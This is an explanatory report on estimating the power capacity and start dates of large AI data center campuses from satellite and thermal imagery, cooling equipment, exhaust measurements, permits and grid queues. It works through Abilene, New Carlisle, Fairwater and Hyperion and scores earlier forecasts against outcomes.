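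Once a building's roof is on, outsiders have to estimate when its computers start. Epoch AI starts from its default of 150 days and adjusts for what it sees. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the start of that campus's first building to six months after its roof was complete, and of the second to eight months after. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished in March 2026, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two running buildings, which suggested that they had not started. A month later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operating, and Epoch AI took this to mean that only the first two buildings were running.

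### The Federation of American Scientists' test

FAS examined two sites to see what images could add to company statements: a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, built by the Gulf developer Khazna, and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. For Ajman, FAS compared free images from May 2024 to November 2025 with Khazna's announcements. For Colossus, it identified the equipment in a detailed image from October 2025, then compared its findings with permits and statements from the local utility.

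Two fenced construction yards were visible at Ajman in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. They were recognizable as an early warning only in hindsight, because nobody had yet confirmed that a data center would be built there. Khazna said in October that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement supported the claim.

The next announcement was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations. The 18-day gap leaves a little room for doubt. An image from late August is more convincing because it shows the steel still nearing completion and part of the foundation bare. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

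Khazna had also promised the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. It later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. FAS puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, so the original 15-month schedule was already optimistic. An analyst with free images could have seen months before the deadline that the schedule was slipping.

In Memphis, the utility had marked two substations on a satellite image and given their capacities as 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation looked about as large as the second, so FAS inferred that its capacity was also 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. The comparison worked partly because the utility had already given the capacity of a similar substation nearby, and outsiders rarely have such a reference.

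Outsiders could count the turbines at the same site directly. According to FAS, xAI's permits covered 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. The October satellite image showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines regulators had approved by then.

FAS concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction at a known site, but much worse for finding an unknown site or seeing what happens inside a finished building. Images from early construction can sometimes help reveal the interior layout, because marks on the foundations may show where the rows of racks will go. The FAS author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI, so the study isn't a fully independent check of Epoch AI's method.

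### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Since the computers' power ends up as heat, the size of the cooling plant suggests an upper limit on how much computing a building can support. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that useful predictors of how much heat a unit can remove include its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space.

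An analyst identifies the cooling units in a detailed image, uses the model to estimate the capacity of each, then applies a formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives facility power. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights. It is between 1 and the peak PUE because the cooling plant's capacity is between the site's IT power and its facility power.

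Epoch AI tested the first part of this method at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there had seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave about 30 MW of cooling per tower, or 210.5 MW in total.

A permit document provided a check. It gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat:

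144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The model was off by less than 1 percent, but this checks only the capacity of the towers, not the IT power they serve. With an assumed peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, so the formula would give 175 to 210 MW of IT power for the building. Epoch AI's current page for the campus lists 79 MW per building, less than half of that, and does not explain the gap. Spare towers could explain part of it, since operators often install extra cooling in case a unit fails. If so, counting towers will overstate the power of any site with a lot of backup cooling.

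### Six estimates at Abilene

When Epoch AI can learn how many chips a building holds, it prefers to work from those:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Lockwood's notes give up to 50,000 GPUs for each Abilene building. Nvidia rates the GPUs in its GB200 systems at up to 1,200 watts each, and Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the server raises that to about 1,840 watts per GPU. Multiplying by 1.14 for IT overhead (switches and management machines) gives about 105 MW of IT power for 50,000 GPUs. A peak PUE of 1.4 brings facility power to about 147 MW.

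Epoch AI compared six estimates of Abilene's facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. For eight buildings, the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW. The two substations can supply 200 MW and 1 GW, a similar total that works out to 150 MW per building.

The companies' own numbers are consistent with the chosen figure. In September 2026, an Oracle executive said that six buildings with a combined 618 MW had been delivered. That is 103 MW per building, the same IT power that Crusoe had reported earlier for each building.

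Abilene is an easy case, however, because its developers published power capacities and chip numbers, and the state has detailed filings on it. Several of the estimates depend on what the companies disclosed, so their narrow range doesn't show how accurately an outsider could estimate the power of a secretive site.

### How large the errors can be

Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4 in either direction, which should hold about 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 500 MW, that gives a range of roughly 357 to 700 MW. This is precise enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 1 GW site, but not to tell whether a campus has just passed a legal threshold.

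According to product specifications, fan speed alone could make the real cooling capacity as much as double or as little as half what the cooling model predicts. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. The model came very close in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true capacity. Where Epoch AI had some other reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

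Those results make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the reference data, and the largest errors were bigger before the adjustment. A fairer test would use new sites and record each estimate before the company disclosed the actual figure.

Misidentifying the equipment can produce a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled units for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Evaporating water removes a lot of heat, so a fan on an evaporative tower can cool far more computing than a similar fan blowing air over dry coils. Each fan at Omaha accounts for about 15 MW of cooling. Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. If they all serve the first building,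 which Epoch AI now puts at 369 MW of IT power, each fan supports only about 2 MW.

Estimates for this site have changed a lot. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) put each planned building at around a gigawatt, with a warning that its figures for Fairwater were more speculative than most. SynMax, which sells infrastructure monitoring, lists the first facility at 114 MW in *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026), less than a third of Epoch AI's current figure. The difference between IT power and facility power can't explain that gap, since peak PUE is seldom above 1.4. Until Microsoft or its utility publishes a number for the building, outsiders should treat both figures with caution.

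Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. This is a serious gap, because Amazon's New Carlisle campus is among the largest in the world. Estimates for such sites have to come from permits, generators, chip numbers or company statements. Epoch AI expects Amazon's building design to become less practical as racks use more power.

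The model also doesn't work at a site until the cooling equipment arrives. OpenAI's planned Shackelford campus, 20 kilometers from Abilene, should eventually have 1,400 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, updated in July 2026, still lists its cooling as unknown. At this stage the estimate depends mostly on what companies have disclosed, even though satellite images already show the site. This limits the model's use for early warning, because the measurement improves as the start date gets closer.

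### Heat and exhaust

Outsiders can look for heat to judge whether a finished campus is running. Electricity readings would show this, but ARI finds that the US collects too little data on individual facilities' electricity use.

SynMax flew a thermal drone over Fairwater in August 2026. Some sections of one building's cooling equipment were warm and others were closer to air temperature, which suggested a partial load. The building next to it gave no strong signal, although Microsoft had declared the facility operational. That building's cooling units are on its sides, where they are mostly hidden from an overhead camera. The midday sun had also warmed the roofs and concrete, which reduced the contrast. Warm cooling equipment is therefore good evidence that a building is running, but the lack of a heat signal may be only weak evidence that it is idle.

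The flight also revealed an error in a commercial database, IIR Energy, which still listed both buildings as under construction. But Microsoft had announced in June that they were operating, so in this case the thermal image only confirmed the start about two months after the company's announcement.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal satellite images often show a data center starting up days or weeks before the company announces it. Because SatVu sells such images, the claim needs an independent test against known start dates. Its HotSat-2 satellite, launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 meters, which is enough to distinguish buildings and large equipment. The images can't show what the computers are doing, since cryptocurrency mines give off heat too. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency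 mining center* describes a SatVu image of one such mine, which has a capacity of 700 MW.

Gas turbines can also be traced by the nitrogen oxides they emit. Gauld and colleagues used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous US every hour, to look for these gases at the power plant for Colossus 2. Each TEMPO pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometers, an area larger than the plant. The researchers averaged two weeks of measurements at a time, rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. They corrected the results using seven US power plants with monitors on their exhaust stacks, because the satellite method had underestimated those plants' emissions by a factor of 1.78.

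The plant first showed up in exhaust measurements in December 2025, emitting about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, give or take 220. Emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026. They rose more slowly than the number of turbines, which suggests that SpaceXAI wasn't running every machine it had installed. Exhaust measurements can thus give a rough idea of how hard the plant is running, which counting turbines can't.

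This signal comes very late, though, because the turbines must already be running. It also depends on how much nitrogen oxide they emit. In late July 2026, only 14 of the 69 turbines had the equipment that removes most of it. The permit for the permanent plant requires that equipment on all 41 turbines, which should together emit about 47 kilograms an hour, too little for TEMPO to detect.

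## How early did the largest existing campuses become visible?

Forecasters want to know about a campus long before heat and exhaust can show that it is running. At Abilene and New Carlisle, land clearing was visible by satellite about 16 months before the first buildings were running. The gap was 33 months at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin and should be about 36 months at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

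Public documents sometimes appeared even earlier, by two and a half years at Abilene. But they often gave a poor idea of each campus's size or left out the AI company that would use it.

In the table, "1 GW" means facility power, and the warning times are in months.

| | Stargate Abilene | New Carlisle | Fairwater Wisconsin | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known public document | December 21, 2021 | April 25, 2024 | March 2023 | October 30, 2024 |
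| First land clearing | May 31, 2024 | February 9, 2024 | July 14, 2023 | December 20, 2024 |
| Power contract or plant approval | Gas permit about August 2024; grid contract unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Gas plants approved August 2025 |
| First power | By September 26, 2025 | About June 23, 2025 | By April 16, 2026 | January 2028 (projected) |
| 1 GW | November 1, 2026 (estimate) | March 23, 2026 (estimate) | May 2028 (projected) | January 2028 (projected) |
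| Model trained there | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None yet |
| **Document to first power** | 45 | 14 | 37 | 38 |
| **Clearing to first power** | 16 | 16 | 33 | 36 |
| **Document to 1 GW** | 58 | 23 | 62 | 38 |
| **Clearing to 1 GW** | 29 | 25 | 58 | 36 |

The New Carlisle document is Amazon's public announcement. Local filings probably came earlier, since crews were already clearing the land, but their dates are unknown. Epoch AI's pages on the four campuses list known or likely users but don't name a model trained at any of them.

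### What Epoch AI's build times measure

Most of these dates come from Epoch AI, which also keeps a dataset of how long large US campuses take to build. Epoch AI measures build time from when land clearing or construction first appears in satellite images or local permits until facility power reaches 1 GW, even if the campus is still growing. It dates first operation from documents that show live electricity use, or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment.

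Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Recent buildings seem to have taken longer. According to Epoch AI, Fairwater's first building had its cooling and generators in place by September 26, 2025, and Microsoft announced 202 days later that it was operational. Epoch AI estimates that one building at New Carlisle took 227 days from roof to operation, and one at Abilene took at least 239. Those two cases are weaker evidence because Epoch AI inferred the start dates partly from how the buildings looked. Still, a finished roof may give closer to seven months' warning than five.

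The 1 GW dates are approximate too. New images and permits arrive irregularly, so a campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time the dataset records it passing 1 GW. Errors in the power estimates can matter even more. New Carlisle had about 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, or 1,092 MW of facility power at the assumed peak PUE of 1.2. If Epoch AI's estimates for the site were too high by a factor of 1.4, the campus would still be below 1 GW today. Such an error looks less likely because Cleanview also concluded from its own satellite analysis that the campus passed 1 GW in March.

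Epoch AI (2025) reported in November that build times for gigawatt-scale data centers "can be 2 years or less." The time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. GlobeSt made the stronger claim that many of the sites were designed to reach full capacity within two years. A campus can pass 1 GW well before it reaches full capacity, as New Carlisle did with less than half of its planned IT power running.

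No campus in the dataset had reached 1 GW at that point, so the range was based on forecasts. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 1 GW in January 2026, 23 months after land clearing, and Abilene in July, after just over two years. It now estimates that they took 25 and 29 months. "Two years or less" was slightly optimistic for both, though two and a half years is still very fast for a gigawatt of new demand.

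The 3.6-year figure matches Amazon's campus at Ridgeland, Mississippi. Land clearing began there in February 2024, and an earlier Epoch AI data table listed completion in September 2027. Mordi describes a chart that also gives 3.6 years for the site. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* now lists completion in September 2028, which would make it 4.6 years. The finished campus would have 840 MW of IT power, only just enough to reach 1 GW of facility power. Fairwater could take 4.8 years on current projections. The chart Mordi describes also shows 8.7 years for Meta's Prometheus, but that includes its years as a conventional data center.

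Epoch AI's wider database includes planned campuses only if construction has started and they have a significant chance of being finished, so the build times describe projects that seem to be succeeding. Someone looking at newly cleared land also has to allow for the chance that the campus never reaches 1 GW.

### Abilene began as a Bitcoin site

The earliest known public document about the Abilene campus came out eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021), the Houston energy company Lancium would build an 800-acre campus for "Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive applications." The campus would start at 200 MW and could expand to more than 1 GW.

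The 1 GW figure turned out to be about right, but it was only an option to expand, and nobody could have known in 2021 that the site would train AI models. The document therefore provides 58 months of warning only in hindsight.

The site's 29-month build time doesn't include earlier work by Lancium, which prepared land and built the site's older substation in 2022. A developer starting on an empty field would have needed to do that work first.

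Crews began clearing land for those buildings on May 31, 2024. Less than three weeks later, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) announced an expanded agreement with Lancium but did not give the project's size or tenant. Crusoe applied for its 360 MW gas plant around August. In November, *Lancium's Clean Campus through Crusoe's 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2024) named Crusoe and gave the building area. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025, eight months before the first building was fully running.

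OpenAI's name appeared late partly because it uses the site through three other companies. Baxtel's *OpenAI* explains that Crusoe built on Lancium's campus and leases the buildings to Oracle, which runs the computing capacity for OpenAI. The land agreement would have identified Lancium to anyone who found it, and the gas permit would have identified Crusoe.

The campus's approximate planned size became clear soon after its user was known. On March 18, 2025, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) announced an expansion under the name Project Radiance, and Crusoe put the enlarged campus at 1.2 GW. This was six months before the first building was fully running and 19 months before the estimated date for the whole campus.

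Abilene's turbines were a poor guide to its size. Cleanview reports that Crusoe ordered ten from GE Vernova in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025. Crusoe chose aeroderivative turbines, which are smaller machines based on jet engines, because heavy-duty turbines would take years longer to arrive. At 36 MW each, all 29 would supply just over 1 GW, close to the campus's facility power. But the orders identified the builder without showing where every turbine would go, and drone images in SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* showed only ten at Abilene in late 2025, one of them visibly giving off exhaust.

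The campus uses both gas and the grid. Its new 1 GW substation was close to completion in January 2026 and looked complete in July, according to Epoch AI. By September, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with about 880 MW of facility power by Epoch AI's ratio. The old 200 MW substation and the ten turbines together could supply only 560 MW, so the six buildings needed the larger grid connection.

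First power at Abilene has several possible dates. IIR Energy's database lists the first two buildings as online on July 31, 2025, while Crusoe announced the start on September 30. Epoch AI's satellite image from September 26 still shows trucks and construction equipment around Building 2, so July looks too early for full operation there. SynMax's thermal images showed warm cooling equipment at both buildings before December 24, the date Epoch AI gives for Building 2. The warm equipment shows that the buildings were using power, but not that every rack was running.

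The campus also went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. A forecaster who treated first power as the start of steady computing would have overestimated how much computing OpenAI could use that winter.

Some of the later construction at Abilene did not belong to OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI dropped an expansion that would have brought the site to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took 900 MW next door. Anyone who kept counting new buildings as OpenAI's would have overstated its capacity there by about 75 percent.

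### New Carlisle was under way before Amazon announced it

Crews started clearing land at New Carlisle eleven weeks before Amazon announced an $11 billion data-center investment there in April 2024. An observer who checked satellite images at the time could have seen a large project, but not that it was for AI.

The announcement identified the owner but gave only a rough idea of the campus's size. Under Epoch AI's cost model, $11 billion would pay for about 920 MW of IT power if it covered only construction, or 290 MW if it also covered the computing equipment. An observer in 2024 had no way to tell which it covered. The higher figure is close to the 910 MW that Epoch AI thinks was running in March 2026, but less than half of the 1,925 MW now planned.

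Amazon announced Project Rainier, its computing project for Anthropic, later that year. SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) reports that the Indiana campus will be used both to train models and to run them day to day. Anthropic's engineers also helped develop the campus's chip, Trainium2, for huge sites like this one, according to The New York Times' *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*.

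Amazon gave the newspaper a tour in June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first seven buildings were already running by then. Someone who learned from that coverage that Anthropic was the user therefore had no warning of first power, but had about nine months' warning before the campus reached 1 GW.

Epoch AI inferred the June start from the roofs, which had been complete for more than five months. A DataCenterNews timeline implies April instead. If April is right, land clearing gave 14 months of warning rather than 16. The latest possible date is October, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, a number that fits seven buildings.

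Outsiders have had better information about the campus's next stage. In November 2025, DataCenterNews reported a planned size of 2.2 GW, 28 months before Epoch AI expects the last buildings to be running. Groundwork for Buildings 19 to 32 was under way by February 2026. An air permit application in May, about 22 months before the expected date, implied 2.3 GW of facility power. The owner and user were already known, so this evidence mainly helped outsiders estimate size and timing.

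The campus reached its first gigawatt on grid power, but the date of its electricity contract is unknown. This is a large gap, because the contract may have come well before the land clearing and could have shown how much power Amazon wanted.

### Fairwater grew far beyond its first plan

In March 2023, Microsoft announced a $1 billion data center at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. According to Epoch AI's cost model, $1 billion would buy between 26 and 83 MW of IT power. The campus is now expected to reach 2,263 MW, at least 27 times as much. The announcement came 37 months before Microsoft said the first building was operational, but it gave almost no warning of a campus this large.

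The land clearing in July 2023 was for the first building. MISO's planning figure of 1,480 MW gave a better idea of the scale, but the date it became public is unknown, so it doesn't give a reliable warning time.

Work on the second phase stopped in January 2025. Epoch AI could see the pause in satellite images, which suggested that the phase would take longer than planned, but the images could not show whether Microsoft had lost interest or was changing the design. By September, Building 2 had a foundation and a finished substation, and the original Building 3 had a foundation.

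By May 2026, grading for nine new buildings had replaced the earlier design in the northwestern part of the site. Epoch AI now assumes that these buildings will take two years, so it estimates that the full campus will be complete in May 2028. Anyone who predicted the campus's final size from the earlier foundations would have relied on an outdated plan.

Fairwater may pass 1 GW sooner than the table shows. Its first two buildings are expected to have 737 MW of IT power in February 2027, which is 884 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. But Fairwater uses air cooling, which tends to need more electricity, and a peak PUE of about 1.36 would put the two buildings above 1 GW. In that case, the warning from land clearing would be 43 months instead of 58.

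Microsoft publicly introduced Fairwater as an AI campus in September 2025, seven months before the first building was operational. PPC Land reports that the company planned to use it for both training and running models. Even now that the first building is running, Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as likely users.

### What Entergy's application revealed about Hyperion

Hyperion gave outsiders the clearest early picture of the four, largely because Meta needed a regulated utility, Entergy, to build power plants. Entergy can charge its customers for a new plant only if Louisiana regulators agree it is needed, so it has to explain to them how much power it plans to add and why.

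Meta privately approached Entergy in January 2024, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*, a commercial profile of the project. Blackridge says local leaders approved financing terms in July without full public disclosure of Meta's role. If so, the July decision came about three months before the earliest document in the table, but the public could learn little from it about who would use the site.

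Entergy's October application for the three gas plants revealed more about size but did not name the customer. The project also had a code name, Project Sucre, according to Data Center Map's *Meta Hyperion Campus*.

An observer who had seen only the application could have estimated the campus's IT power by assuming that the plants would match its facility power. Dividing the plants' 2,262 MW by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives about 1,900 MW, which is about 16 percent higher than the 1,632 MW that Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now projects. This isn't an independent test, because Epoch AI also used the application and the campus isn't running yet. A utility may also build more capacity than one customer needs, to cover outages. But the application was a far better guide than the $10 billion investment that Meta announced in December (Fortune, 2026), which would imply between 260 and 830 MW under Epoch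 AI's cost model.

Meta's announcement identified the customer five weeks after the application. Crews began clearing land 16 days later. Hyperion is therefore the only one of the four campuses where an observer could have known both the approximate size and the user before land clearing began, about three years before the projected start.

Regulators approved the gas plants in August 2025, eight months after clearing began, so someone watching satellite images would have learned about the project before the approval. The application was the useful early sign, and the approval mainly made the plants more likely to go ahead.

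The application was less useful for timing. Entergy expected the first plants to start running around late 2028, but Epoch AI expects the first phase of the campus in January 2028, based on a statement from Meta. Epoch AI also expects grid equipment for a 1.8 GW load to be in service in December 2026, so the campus may not have to wait for the new plants.

Meta's campus could start earlier than Epoch AI projects. The first two buildings had roofs by April 2026, and their cooling was well advanced. Under the 150-day rule they could have been ready in September, but the grid supply wasn't due until December. If Meta starts them in early 2027, land clearing will have given about two years' warning of first power, rather than three.

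Crusoe didn't have to file an application like Entergy's for its gas plant at Abilene, because Texas lets private companies build power plants without proving to a utility regulator that they are needed. The plant therefore had an air permit but no public case about who needed the power. State rules can affect warning time as much as construction does.

After the first plans became public, Hyperion's possible growth was harder to follow. *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth* (Anderson, 2025) describes the original site as 2,250 acres of former state land. In February 2026, Fortune reported an apparent expansion and said local communities could struggle to spot such changes in time to raise concerns. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) reports $875 million in contracts with Louisiana businesses and names the three general contractors, whose accounts of the work can help outsiders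 follow it. Meta says the Hyperion cluster will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that this much will be built at Holly Ridge alone.

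## How reliable are forecasts made from construction plans?

Meta's 5 GW plan for Hyperion is one of many that are far larger than anything under construction. Planned dates also tend to be too early, even for campuses well under way. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected when five US campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power. Three reached it two to four months later than projected, and the other two still hadn't by late November 2026.

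Requests for grid power are much weaker evidence. Many of them duplicate one another, and many will never lead to a campus.

### Why grid queues overstate demand

A developer that wants one campus may request power at several sites, because it doesn't know which utility can connect it first. It then keeps the best offer and drops the rest. If an AI company invites bids for a 1 GW campus, five competing developers may each file a request, and the queues will show 5 GW of demand for a single project. Other applicants have no customer yet and hope to secure land with a grid connection, then sell it to a company that needs one.

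These requests have grown fastest in Texas. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, counted 63 GW of requests from large customers at the end of 2024, about 226 GW in November 2025, and about 474 GW by August 2026. Its peak demand in August 2023, a record at the time, was 85.5 GW.

The first two totals are comparable because they come from the same ERCOT series. Both cover projects at every stage, from requests with no engineering study to sites that ERCOT has cleared to connect. Data centers made up nearly three-quarters of the November total. The August figure also counts requests, but the comparison is less certain because ERCOT was moving in 2026 from studying large customers one at a time to studying them in batches. Such a change can prompt developers to file early and can affect which requests are counted, so some of the rise since November may not reflect new plans.

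ERCOT adjusts the requests in its queue when it forecasts demand. In its 2025 long-term outlook, it assumed that data centers would start 180 days later than their developers had requested and use about half the requested power.

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area, had about 30 GW of data-center requests before state regulators approved a new tariff in July 2025, and about 13 GW of formal requests a few months later. Under the tariff, new data centers above 25 MW have to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. This requirement lasts up to 12 years. They also have to show that they can afford the power, and they owe a fee if they cancel.

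A drop of more than half suggests that much of the old queue was speculative, but the exact share is unclear. The 30 GW included inquiries that never became formal applications. Some developers may also have moved real projects to another state or decided to generate their own power.

Texas has relied more on disclosure. Under Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, a customer asking for 75 MW or more must tell the utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead it to change or withdraw this one. It must also show that it controls the site and pay at least $100,000 for the first study. The fee is trivial for a campus that would cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power under Epoch AI's cost model. The disclosure is more useful because it can reveal the same project filed twice, and auditors can ask developers already in the queue the same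 question. But developers don't have to disclose requests in other states, and the disclosures go to the utility, so outside forecasters still can't tell which requests overlap.

### How many announced campuses get built

Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers, expects operators to eventually use about 25 percent of the power planned for large new campuses. Its report *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers 377 publicly announced proposals since 2021 for campuses of more than 100 MW. The institute expects half of them to be built and half of those to reach their planned power.

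That 25 percent is a rough estimate. Multiplying one half by one half leaves out power from campuses that open but fall short of their plans, so the true share could be higher. It also treats large and small projects alike, although seven proposals account for 45 of the total 306 GW. If a few of those seven fail, the share could be much lower.

The record doesn't yet show how reliable these forecasts are, because most older projects are still unresolved. Of the proposals from 2021 to 2024, Uptime Institute classes 3 percent as canceled and 48 percent as uncertain, delayed or stalled. Another 37 percent are moving ahead but have nothing running, and only 12 percent have an early phase in operation. The false-alarm rate of about half is therefore mostly a judgment about projects that could still be completed or canceled.

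Developers announced data center proposals totaling 181 GW in 2025, twice the 2024 figure, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts another 84 in the first half of 2026.

The announced size of Meta's Hyperion data center is much larger than outsiders can support with evidence. Uptime Institute lists it at 7,000 MW. Epoch AI projects 1,632 MW of IT power, or about 1,960 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, which is 28 percent of the announced figure. Meta could still build the rest, but a forecast of 7,000 MW for 2028 would probably be too high by a factor of more than three.

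Uptime's 25 percent figure is for announced campuses, so applying it to ERCOT's queue would be a mistake. The queue also contains unannounced requests, including several for the same project. Applying the figure would still leave almost 119 GW of new demand, well above the 2023 peak for the whole Texas grid.

Announced opening dates also tend to be optimistic. According to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), developers of nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 GW initially claimed 2026 opening dates. By April, SynMax expected about 200 projects totaling 10 GW to open that year. Some of the other 20 GW may open in 2027, so this comparison mixes delays with cancellations.

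### The April 2026 warning about delays

In April 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on SynMax's analysis of data centers due for completion that year. SynMax found that about 40 percent of the sites, including projects for Microsoft and OpenAI, were at risk of missing their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

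SynMax used satellite images to see whether each site had reached milestones such as land clearing and foundation work. It then checked the results against company statements, permits and interviews with people on the ground. Construction executives described a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters.

SynMax judges whether a site is late by comparing it with normal construction times, which it measured for 138 projects due to open in 2025, with about 9 GW of capacity between them. It timed each project from land clearing to the first structure and then to completion. It uses these times to estimate the earliest, median and latest opening dates for newer projects. The 138 projects are a different group from the 2026 sites behind the 40 percent figure.

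The 2025 projects were built about five months faster than SynMax's older models assumed, and large campuses were built as quickly as small ones. Delays can still be widespread if companies shortened their promised schedules by more than construction sped up. The benchmarks may also be a little optimistic, because they cover only projects that broke ground and leave extreme delays out of the medians. SynMax sells these forecasts, so an independent check would be useful.

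A delay of only three months is hard to detect from outside. Epoch AI expects its estimated start dates to be within six months of the true date about 80 percent of the time. If SynMax's errors are similar, some of the sites it flagged will open on time, and some it didn't flag will be late.

The evidence of delay was much stronger at Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. The 1,200-acre site is planned to have ten buildings and 1.4 GW of capacity, and Tom's Hardware gives its delivery date as the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, only one of which had any sign of a building. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At another OpenAI site, a 1.2 GW campus in Milam County, only one building was under construction.

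When Vantage, the developer of the Shackelford campus, announced it in August 2025, it scheduled only the first building for the second half of 2026. The nine unbuilt buildings in April were therefore not evidence of a missed deadline, but the site was almost empty, so even the first building seemed to be running late.

The companies rejected the analysis. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that its construction was on schedule and would speed up. Oracle said that every data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time. SB Energy, the developer in Milam County, said its project was on pace to be one of the fastest of its kind. None of these statements included a detailed schedule that outsiders could check.

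Later estimates support SynMax on Shackelford. In June, Epoch AI expected the first computing equipment there to run in January 2027. By September, it expected nothing to run there or in Milam County before July 2027. If that forecast is right, the first Shackelford building will miss the end of 2026 by at least six months.

Several other campuses slipped between those two editions of Epoch AI's data:

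| Campus | Next stage | June 2026 estimate | September 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Growth to about 1,037 MW | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Goodnight, Texas | First building | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Amazon, Madison County | Computing capacity more than doubles | September 2026 | After March 2027 |
| Google New Albany, Ohio | Next expansion | December 2026 | August 2026 |

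The New Albany expansion, by contrast, arrived four months early. These are changes in an outsider's estimates, so some may reflect better evidence about a site rather than slower work there.

### Scoring Epoch AI's projections

The five dates Epoch AI published on November 4, 2025, provide a better test because they were specific and all fell within nine months. They referred to facility power, but Epoch's current site data gives IT power. To make the figures comparable, the table uses a peak PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) of 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for Colossus 2, and Abilene's own ratio of about 1.43. For the Microsoft and Meta sites, it uses a range of 1.2 to 1.4.

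| Campus | Projected date for 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 | Facility power | Reached 1 GW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026 | 636 MW | 763–890 MW | Not yet | 8 months so far |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 811–946 MW | Not yet | 6 months so far |
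| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | About 1,180 MW | November 2026 (estimate) | 4 months |

The conversion greatly affects how late the projection appears. New Carlisle didn't pass 1 GW of IT power until October, so measuring the projection against that date would make it nine months late instead of two. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, could lead readers to make this mistake because it describes Epoch AI's 1 GW milestones as IT power.

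All five projections were too early. If early and late errors were equally likely and independent, that would happen about once in 32 tries. The errors probably aren't independent, because the same people made all five estimates with the same methods on the same day, and shortages of workers or equipment can delay many sites at once. Still, a forecaster using similar projections should probably add about four months, the median delay here.

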